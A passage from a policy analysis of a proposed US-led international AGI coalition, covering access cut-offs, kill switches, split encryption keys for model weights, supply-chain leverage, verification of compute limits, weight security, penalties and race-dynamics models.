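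The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the rule on 15 November (BIS, 2026). Signing the Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains did not exempt a country from it. Israel has signed, but Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. Britain signed too, and Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were due to follow, but these governments' access to the best models still depended on an unpublished American framework. None of the declaration's announced working groups is responsible for guaranteeing members access to models.

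### Would a treaty have prevented it?

The June cut-off did not break a promise to allies, because Washington had made none. Foreign users had contracts with a company, and the government used export controls that it could impose alone. The cut-off is good evidence that an American administration can withdraw access quickly and may do so with little consultation. Because no promise was broken, it is weaker evidence that the United States would violate a treaty under which other governments had votes.

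How much a duty to consult would restrain the leading state depends partly on that state's motive. Leicht argues that the administration was responding to a domestic cybersecurity worry, chose export controls because they were quick, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, even a modest duty to consult might have helped, since officials would have had to hear allies' objections. It would do much less against a president who intended to coerce allies.

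Voting rights would help the other members only if the United States needed their votes to cut off access. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to decide when to deploy a model, but its list of major decisions does not include withdrawing a model or closing one country's access to it. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could repeat the June cut-off with its own 52% of the votes and not break the treaty. Making any suspension of a member's access a major decision could fix this, perhaps with an exception for short emergency suspensions that lapse unless the members confirm them.

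The draft also has no article on withdrawal. American presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. A coalition could ask Congress to pass a law requiring written reasons and a notice period before officials suspend a member's access. Companies could enforce those requirements in court, though a future Congress could repeal the law. Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process in June, though with its own releases in mind.

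June's cut-off may also have been short because it hurt Americans. Anthropic had to suspend a product with hundreds of millions of users, many of them voters and businesses in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers adopt them, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, which would reduce domestic pressure to end the next suspension.

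### Kill switches and data centres abroad

Laws and votes may not restrain a determined leader, so Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. All nine founding members would have kill switches, and half of the project's computing would be outside the United States.

A kill switch has to work in a building that the leader may already control. If the machines stop when they receive a signal, American officials could cut the connection and keep them running. In Bostrom's version, the machines need regular messages from abroad to keep running, so cutting the connection would shut them down. With either design, someone with enough time inside the building could replace the part that enforces the shutdown.

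A kill switch could also be misused. Suppose any one of the nine founders can stop the whole project, and each has a 1% chance each year of doing so by mistake or for blackmail. The chance of at least one such shutdown is about 8.6% a year. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce it to less than 0.01%, if their mistakes were independent. But three governments might act too slowly to stop a real takeover.

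A threat to shut down the AGI for everyone could deter an attempt to seize it, but would be hard to believe in response to a less serious breach. If Washington suspended one ally's access for three weeks, that ally would gain nothing by shutting down the model that its own hospitals and everyone else's use.

Data centres abroad are more useful in a limited dispute. A country that hosts an unlocked copy of the model could keep running it after Washington closed the country's accounts. If the eight other founders shared their half equally, each would host about 6% of the project's computing, which is enough for important public uses but far too little to match the United States. This protection requires usable copies of the model in more countries, which makes theft easier.

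### Splitting the key

If technically feasible, Forethought's other safeguard would split the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them.

The usual way to do this is to encrypt the file with a key, a long secret number, and split the key. Adi Shamir published a method for splitting secrets, called threshold secret sharing, in 1979. In the simplest case, any two people can recover the secret but one cannot. If the secret is 7, the person splitting it draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it. The first gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7. One person alone has a single point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

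To require six people, use a curve that takes six points to determine:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, the other five coefficients are random, and each founder gets one point on the curve. Five founders who pool their points still learn nothing about s, because for every possible value of s there is a curve that fits all five points. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so the points give no hint of the secret's size.

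The mathematics is reliable, and all founders have equal power under it. Any six of the nine could unlock the weights, so any four could keep them locked by refusing to cooperate. But six of America's eight partners could unlock the weights without American consent, and because half of the computing would be abroad, they might have the machines to run the model. Washington would probably demand that its part of the key always be required. That is easy to arrange, and the allies could still refuse to unlock the weights.

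Splitting the encryption key among the founders would protect the model's weights only in storage, and a useful model is usually running. Chips cannot do ordinary calculations on encrypted weights, so the machines that run or train the model hold an unencrypted copy in memory. If the United States hosted the training, it could copy the finished weights before anyone encrypted them, without needing the other founders' parts of the key.

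Engineers can narrow this gap. Some chips decrypt data only inside a protected area and let outsiders verify which software they are running. But researchers with physical access to the machines have broken such protections, and a government that took over a data centre would have that access. The companies that design the leading AI chips are also American and subject to US government orders. Other techniques can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

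Whoever controlled a model stronger than Mythos 5 could also use it to attack the software behind its kill switches. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 itself is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The other founders could use the stronger model to find the flaws first, but only while they still had access to it.

Even with the weights locked, the project's engineers would still know how to make them. Suppose the final training run took three months on all of the project's machines. The United States, with half of the machines and many of the engineers, could repeat the run in about six months if the work scaled smoothly. The split key would therefore delay the United States by about half a year, which could be valuable to the allies if they still had some way to respond.

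### Withholding machines and chips

The other members' main response to a broken promise would be to withhold the supplies that American developers need. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers for those machines. Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chip factories, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

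| What the allies could withhold | When American developers would feel it | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | After a year or more | Block the American-made parts that ASML needs |
| Spare parts and servicing for existing machines | Within months | The same, and press Taiwan and South Korea to keep factories running |
| Fast memory chips | Within months | Buy more from Micron, an American producer |
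| Specialised chemicals from Japan | When stocks run out | Build up stocks and fund other suppliers |

All of these measures work more slowly than closing an account. If the Netherlands had stopped exporting chipmaking machines on 12 June, Fable 5 would have been available again long before any American developer ran short of chips. Chips already in data centres would also have kept working. Withholding supplies could therefore delay the next generation of models but not quickly restore access to the current one.

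A Dutch cutoff of chipmaking machines would also hit other countries first. Most advanced AI chips for American companies are made in Taiwan, so the Dutch could do little harm to the United States without harming Taiwan. ASML would lose sales, and it makes part of its most advanced machines in San Diego. The United States has used its control over American technology before to help persuade the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops for their defence. A threat from any one of these countries is hard to believe except in an emergency.

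Leicht thinks a threat could work if a whole coalition made it and asked for something small. His middle-power project would demand only that Washington let Nvidia keep selling it chips. He still calls the tactic a highly risky bet.

Members of an AGI coalition would be asking for much more than chips, because they would want continued use of a model that American security agencies might consider too dangerous to share. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby for the allies. The company would fear losing its suppliers just as much as in a dispute over chips, but officials opposed to sharing the model would have stronger reasons to refuse.

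Forethought argues that, before a deal, the threat would be most credible if governments believed they were about to lose all influence over AGI, because the cost of a trade war would then look small. After a deal, the allies might have the same motive but much less to withhold, because the plan appeals to Washington partly by promising it a secure supply of chips. Allies that made this promise unconditionally would give up their best means of enforcing the rest of the agreement.

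Members could deliver machines and memory in stages, with each year's delivery depending on the access they received the year before. They could also keep their research teams together so that they could restart their own programmes if the United States cut them off. The United States would then have more to lose from breaking its promises, but only while it still needed the next delivery. Members would have to obtain anything they wanted to keep after that, such as a working model in data centres they controlled, while the United States still depended on them.

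## Whether members' obligations can be checked and enforced

Other members, like the leading state, might break their commitments. They would promise not to train frontier models outside the project, to police misuse on their territory, and to guard any weights they host. A member could gain by secretly breaking these promises, so the coalition needs a good chance of detecting violations and penalties severe enough to deter them.

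Suppose secret cheating is worth G to a member. If the coalition catches it, the member loses that gain and is expelled, which costs it L. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when pL ≥ (1 − p)G. Solving for p gives the compliance condition:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If a member would gain 50 by cheating undetected and lose 100 by being caught and expelled, the chance of detection must be at least one third to deter cheating. If good open-weight models reduce the loss from expulsion to 20, the chance must be at least 71%. Open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier therefore make membership less attractive and cheating harder to deter.

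The chance of detection grows the longer a secret programme runs. A programme with a 15% chance of discovery each year has a 39% chance over three years, which is enough in the first case. In the second case, the yearly chance would have to be about 34%. Discovery also has to come before the member finishes its model.

If the coalition wrongly expelled 5% of honest members, the minimum in the first case would rise from 33% to 37%, because honesty would offer less protection against expulsion. Honest countries would also have less reason to join.

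### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of a training limit into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and checking that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous training falls.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment much like a hospital's. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. There are also far more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres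 above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government has hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on the coalition's limit. The table assumes H100s running at half their top speed.

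| Size of hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (draft agreement to halt superintelligence) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Forethought's plan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 chips | 3 hours | 4 months |

Forethought's limit would be much easier to police than the stricter one. A site just small enough to escape reliable satellite detection would need more than three years to exceed Forethought's limit, but only about a day to exceed the stricter one.

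Sales records can help find the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Many of these may belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But if they were as powerful as H100s, a tenth of them could exceed even Forethought's limit in about four months, so sales records are not yet enough to verify compliance with it.

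People who know about a secret programme may be a better source. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have found it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for investigators to interview many of them. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

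### Checking what known chips are doing

It is harder for inspectors to check what chips are being used for than where they are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They give their highest rating to three ways of confirming a chip's location: visiting the site, asking the owner to send back a randomly chosen chip within a day or two, and timing the chip's replies to trusted servers. They rate the methods for checking a chip's use as low or medium in effectiveness. Knowing where a chip is often suffices to enforce an export control, but enforcing a limit on training requires knowing what the chip is used for.

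*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to check how a data centre's chips are used. The data centre keeps a log of every job. Inspectors rerun some of the jobs on machines that both sides trust, to check the log's accuracy. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

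The compute limit also greatly affects how much chip time inspectors would have to account for. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 278 million H100-hours at half the chips' peak speed, and a site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million available in a year. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for at least 68% of the site's hours. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for 99.97%. A country with ten such sites could combine the unexplained hours from all of them, so inspectors would have to account for 97% even under the 10²⁷ limit.

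Most of the more advanced methods are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 of them in April.

| Method | What it could establish | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought a chip | In use, but weak against a sophisticated buyer |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site | In use, but slow and labour-intensive |
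| Timed replies | Roughly where a chip is running | Prototype; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| Cloud providers' records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Providers already collect them for billing |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works when the provider cooperates |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research |
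| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype |

Meters built into chips would come closest to measuring what a training limit restricts. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the meters would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. Devices that monitor data entering and leaving a cluster might avoid the need for new chips, but the one described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is still a schematic design.

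Classification software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the training. Even 95% accuracy is too low for a flag to justify a penalty on its own, so a flag should lead to an inspection. If five of 1,000 data centres were cheating and a test were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would probably flag all five cheats, but also about 50 honest sites.

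Inspectors can be deceived as well. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China and misleading inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They also doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security has enough money and modern technology for the job. They think the $450 million that the administration has requested for the bureau for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap.

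Congress may soon require more. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, though neither the act nor the bill had yet become law. Accounts differ on what the act would require. Avellar and Grunewald quote a version that requires exported chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification". But when a House committee approved the act in March, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that the act would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off.

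If members don't trust the technology, they can fall back on more intrusive checks. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could start immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the most extreme fallback, in which states switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A state that did this couldn't use those chips to run existing models either, so it would give up much more to comply with the limit.

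### Why a fixed limit ages

The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep restricting the same capability. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train a model in about 43 days that would have taken it 3.2 years to train three years earlier.

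Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could make the coalition's limit far too loose before members could meet.

A limit on the main training run also misses capability that developers can add by training a finished model further, transferring abilities to it from a larger one, or letting it use more computing power when it answers.

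The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As training runs have grown, more models have crossed that threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest models. But a coalition trying to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold, and each reduction would bring more of its members' ordinary AI companies under its controls.

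The draft agreement's restrictions on research are meant to slow this process. Inspectors could review declared training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might indicate forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such reviews work only to the extent that the monitoring system covers the world's chips. The reviews would also give inspectors a close look at a company's most valuable secrets.

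### Policing misuse at home

A government can police misuse partly by making companies check their customers. Before selling chips or renting out computing power, a company would confirm who the buyer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. Avellar and Grunewald think automated searches of corporate filings could reveal hidden owners. These checks work best before a sale, since they can't show what a customer does afterwards.

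Usage monitoring can fill part of that gap. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. One provider's total doesn't include what the customer rents elsewhere, so governments would have to combine the providers' figures. To catch someone using a model for a cyberattack, the company running the model would also have to screen the requests users send it. American developers do this for their own services, but in a country that hosts the weights, a local licensee would do the screening under local supervision.

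Members would also need to report serious incidents to one another, because someone who misuses a model in one country may try again in another. The EU already requires developers of models above its threshold to report such incidents. But governments might prefer to stay silent. If a member would lose 20 units of trust and access by admitting an incident, but faced a 30% risk of a 40-unit penalty for hiding it, hiding it would bring a smaller average loss of 12. The coalition could encourage honest reports by promising not to demote a member for an incident it disclosed promptly.

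Distillation would weaken the training limit as well as the supplier's lead. A member could use API outputs to train a capable model with less computing power. The supplier can forbid this in its terms, limit each customer's usage and close suspicious accounts. For further enforcement, it would depend on the member's government, which might welcome a local company catching up.

The same problem affects misuse policing in general. Suppose better enforcement costs a government 10 a year and prevents 100 of harm, of which 95 would fall on other countries. Enforcement would leave the world 90 better off but the government 5 worse off. The government has a reason to act only if the coalition adds a reward for enforcing or an expected penalty for failing to, worth at least 5, or makes it pay for some of the harm abroad. Lax rules may also attract business, so tightening them could increase the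 government's loss.

Stopping chip smuggling depends heavily on foreign governments. American export law covers companies abroad that resell the chips, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that US officials may need the local government's cooperation to see those companies' records. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Some of the smuggled chips pass through third countries, where dealers profit from the trade and any military harm is likely to fall elsewhere.

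Governments can also hesitate to restrain their own companies. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign to remove a defence bill measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

### Guarding the weights

A government that hosts weights has to protect them from the best intelligence services in the world. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, though the best-protected developers may do better now. In April 2026, Ansari described a substantial but narrowing gap between the chip protections companies sell to cloud customers and those that would resist a state with physical access to the machines. He also reported that the protections on sale did not yet work across many AI chips at once, as a frontier model requires.

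Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because they can't expect to make hardware tamper-proof. That standard is reasonable for a chip that measures computing, since inspectors can respond when they find a broken seal. It is less helpful for protecting model weights, because a thief would already have a copy by the time inspectors found the tampering.

Each additional site gives thieves another chance. If every site has an independent 2% risk of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft is:

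| Sites holding usable weights | In one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 86.7% |

To keep the total risk for ten sites at 2% a year, the coalition would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.2%. A single weak site can greatly increase the total. Ten sites with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 9.6%, but if one of them has a 10% risk instead, the total rises to 17.8%.

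The risks would not be independent. If all the sites ran the same security software, one flaw could expose them all. Sharing software would make the chance of at least one theft lower than in the table, but the chance of several sites failing together higher. A second theft of the same model adds little harm if the first thief has already published it, so the chance of at least one theft matters most to the coalition.

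Splitting the encryption key would not remove these risks, because each site runs a decrypted copy of the model. A coalition that wanted fewer targets could host the model in two or three countries and give the other members guaranteed computing time there. Those members would then have to trust the hosts not to cut them off.

Theft is also hard to punish fairly. A government that passes weights to a friendly state can claim that spies stole them, and investigators may never prove otherwise. The coalition could instead penalise poor security, whatever caused the loss. But a member that feared losing its tier might then conceal a theft that the others urgently needed to know about.

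### Choosing a penalty

The coalition could withdraw an offender's access for a few months, move it down a tier, stop selling it chips or exclude it from all AI trade. The costs in the table are illustrative and assume that a member loses the gain of 50 if caught.

| Penalty | Cost to the offender | Chance of detection needed | When the offender feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of model access | 10 | 83% | The same day |
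| Demotion by one tier | 30 | 63% | Within weeks |
| Loss of new chips | 60 | 45% | As its current chips become outdated |
| Exclusion from AI trade | 100 | 33% | At once for services, later for hardware |

Suspension suits small breaches and cases where the evidence is still unclear, because the coalition can easily reverse it. It would do little to deter a government from secretly building a frontier model.

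Demotion works best when the gap between tiers is large. In Forethought's plan, an ordinary member demoted to good standing would lose its votes and its right to buy frontier chips. A country already in good standing could only be excluded, so the coalition would have only a very severe penalty for the countries that gain least from membership. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent. Syria lost some of its rights and privileges as a member after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, but those rights were presumably worth much less to its government than the weapons.

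Heavier penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a complete ban on sales there would be costly for the Netherlands. A threat to exclude a large customer is therefore less believable than a threat to exclude a small one.

### Who would vote for it

Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement, which the nine founders together barely have if all equity carries votes. Suppose one of the eight American allies among them is accused, and the eight have equal stakes. If the accused couldn't vote and its share didn't count toward the total, the other founders would hold 66.4%, just short of two-thirds, and would need support from at least one other shareholder.

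Punishing the United States would be much harder. With 52% of the vote, it could block any penalty against itself. Even if it couldn't vote, the eight allies would hold 15 of the remaining 48 points and need 17 more to impose a penalty. The draft agreement to halt superintelligence has a similar weakness, because its council can act only if both the United States and China agree.

If a coalition made decisions by consensus, any member that broke its obligations could veto the response. The commission that handled disputes under New START worked by consensus and could do nothing when Russia stopped attending. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas, which left both sides with less information. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate exports of arms and sensitive technology, also works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia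 has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists.

Allies may be reluctant to punish one another even when they have enough votes to do so. In November 2003, EU finance ministers suspended the sanctions procedure against France and Germany, which had broken the limit on budget deficits. The EU later changed its rules so that some penalties would apply unless a large majority voted against them. In 2016, when Spain and Portugal faced fines under the new rules, the EU set the fines at zero. Deficits are much less dangerous than secret AI programmes, so governments might be tougher in an AI coalition. But they would also depend more on one another for chips, intelligence and defence.

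The United States puts pressure on its allies when it thinks its security is at stake. The Match Act, which lawmakers want in the defence bill, would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act would be a sign that Washington can make allies help punish a rival, but weaker evidence that allies would punish each other or that Washington would punish an ally it needed.

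Belfield's plan would reduce the need for votes by making chip imports depend on an inspection agency's certificate. Governments would still appoint the people who run the agency, and could pressure them before they reached a finding. But a government protecting an ally would have to interfere with a technical judgement, which is more embarrassing than abstaining in a vote.

### After a member has the weights

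The compliance condition changes when an offender can keep what it gained. A country expelled after copying the weights still has the model. The expected penalty, pL, must then be at least as large as the whole gain, so the condition becomes:

p ≥ G / L

If a member gains 50 from a violation and loses 100 if expelled, the minimum chance of detection needed to deter the violation rises from one third to one half. If the member loses only 20 from expulsion, even certain detection is not enough to deter it.

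The coalition could still withhold future models, new chips and trade. Losing future models would hurt most when the frontier was moving quickly, because the offender's copy would soon be out of date. Under a halt there would be no better model to withhold, so the coalition would have to rely on chip restrictions and sanctions. A remote off-switch could disable the offender's machines, but Ansari says switches built into chips need research, and thinks many states would refuse to give anyone such power over them.

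Beyond that, members could try to disrupt the offender's AI programme, as the draft agreement allows. This might succeed against a small state, unless the model weights had already spread, but it could start a war if the offender had nuclear weapons.

A safer approach is to give members custody only of older models and run the newest in data centres where the coalition could still cut off access. If a member's copy was hardly better than an open-weight model, the member would gain little by misusing it, but custody would also be a much smaller reward for giving up a frontier programme.

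## Whether tiers slow the race or lower safety standards

Even if every member kept its promises, a coalition could make AI more dangerous by driving outsiders to take bigger risks or by giving members reasons to relax their safety rules. Supporters of joint projects expect a coalition to make AI safer. They think developers skimp on safety because they fear coming second, and would be more careful if they had fewer competitors or lost less by coming second.

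### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

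A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest if teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

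Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Because a winner avoids disaster 90% of the time, this adds about 0.009 to the team's chance of winning safely. The cut also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the winner causes a disaster half the time.

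For n teams, the result is:

s = µ / (en), and the risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. When µ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so a team gains very little by skimping on safety.

### Fewer racers and a smaller loss

A coalition could reduce the risk by merging teams, which lowers n, or by sharing the winner's benefits, which lowers e. A country certain to get half the value of a rival's success would have an enmity of 0.5. The table uses the formula with µ = 1.

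| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the model, the risk is 80% with five hostile teams. Merging them into two reduces it to 50%, sharing half the benefits instead reduces it to 60%, and doing both removes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) bases its proposal that AI companies promise to share very large profits on the same model.

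Nobody can measure µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is that the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a coalition that reduces one can lose the benefit by raising the other. Suppose four of five teams with an enmity of 0.5 merge and exclude the fifth. If enmity stays the same, the risk falls from 60% to zero. If exclusion doubles enmity to 1, the risk is 50%. At 1.25, when each side would rather see a disaster than the other's victory, the risk is 60%, the same as before the merger.

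The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose only once, cannot make agreements and differ only in luck. In practice, a merged coalition would probably be more capable than its rival.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Coalition members would report large training runs and admit inspectors, so competitors would also know more about each other. In the model, this can increase the risk, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

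In that version, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter determines how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and 95% when it is 30. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

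In the model, openness leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to take more risks if they discover they are close. In the main simulation, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Learning about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the United States, believing it was well behind, built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close contest and pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not been treating as urgent.

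A coalition with a wide lead could therefore benefit from openness. Late in a close race, it might do better to share accident reports and safety methods without publishing a ranking of models. Even sharing safety methods might not help, because a developer that learns a safer method can use it to move faster. For example, a new technique might cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, but the developer could then speed up until the chance is 20% again.

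Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the eventual loser tests dangerous systems. In such races, each state has less reason to be careful, because its own caution prevents a smaller share of the total danger. This supports limiting the number of places that train frontier models, even if the coalition cannot stop its main rival.

### Excluded states may race harder

Exclusion can raise enmity directly, because a country that expects nothing from a coalition's success has more to fear from it. Exclusion can also create a protected market for domestic suppliers. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in its annual report that it was effectively shut out of China's market for data centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that this had helped competitors build larger networks of customers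 and developers. At a Shanghai conference in July, Huawei presented a system that links many of its own chips to train large models.

Nvidia's account is not neutral, because the company wants to sell to China. American controls also seem to have restricted what Chinese developers can do. Exclusion can therefore leave a rival country less able to compete but more motivated to do so, at least if it can build substitutes, as China can.

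A more intense race could also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting.

One remedy is to give outsiders a stake in the coalition's success, as Forethought's "good standing" tier would. This could help even if the coalition still feared a rival's victory. In the two-team example with µ = 1, if a promise of benefits lowers only the outsider's enmity, from 1 to 0.5, solving the game again gives a safety level of 0.78 for the outsider and 0.68 for the coalition, up from 0.5 for both. The coalition's level rises because its competitor is less reckless. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 28%, and the coalition's chance of winning rises to 60%.

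This calculation assumes that the coalition gives up little by sharing and that the outsider believes the promise. After the American cut-off of June 2026, which applied even to allies, a rival would have good reason to doubt such a promise. Benefits that outsiders receive before AGI arrives would be more convincing than a claim on profits afterwards.

### Rival blocs and China's offer

If a second bloc offers similar benefits with fewer duties, a coalition may have to relax its terms to keep members. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best available test of this. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela,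 Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and China is seeking AI partnerships with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training offer is small, at about eight places a year per country if divided equally among 130 countries. China's open-weight models are probably worth far more to these countries, but anyone can download them without joining WAICO.

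Membership may appeal more for its status. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A US-led coalition that offered API access without a vote would have trouble matching that status, though WAICO's founders have yet to show how much a seat there is worth.

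So far this competition has not clearly lowered any safety standard. WAICO's founding agreement aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua, but none of its reported terms limits training or requires inspections. The American-led Pax Silica declaration does not limit training either, so WAICO has no American training limit to undercut. The two groups also seem to have recruited different countries, since none of the founders named above was among Pax Silica's first ten signatories.

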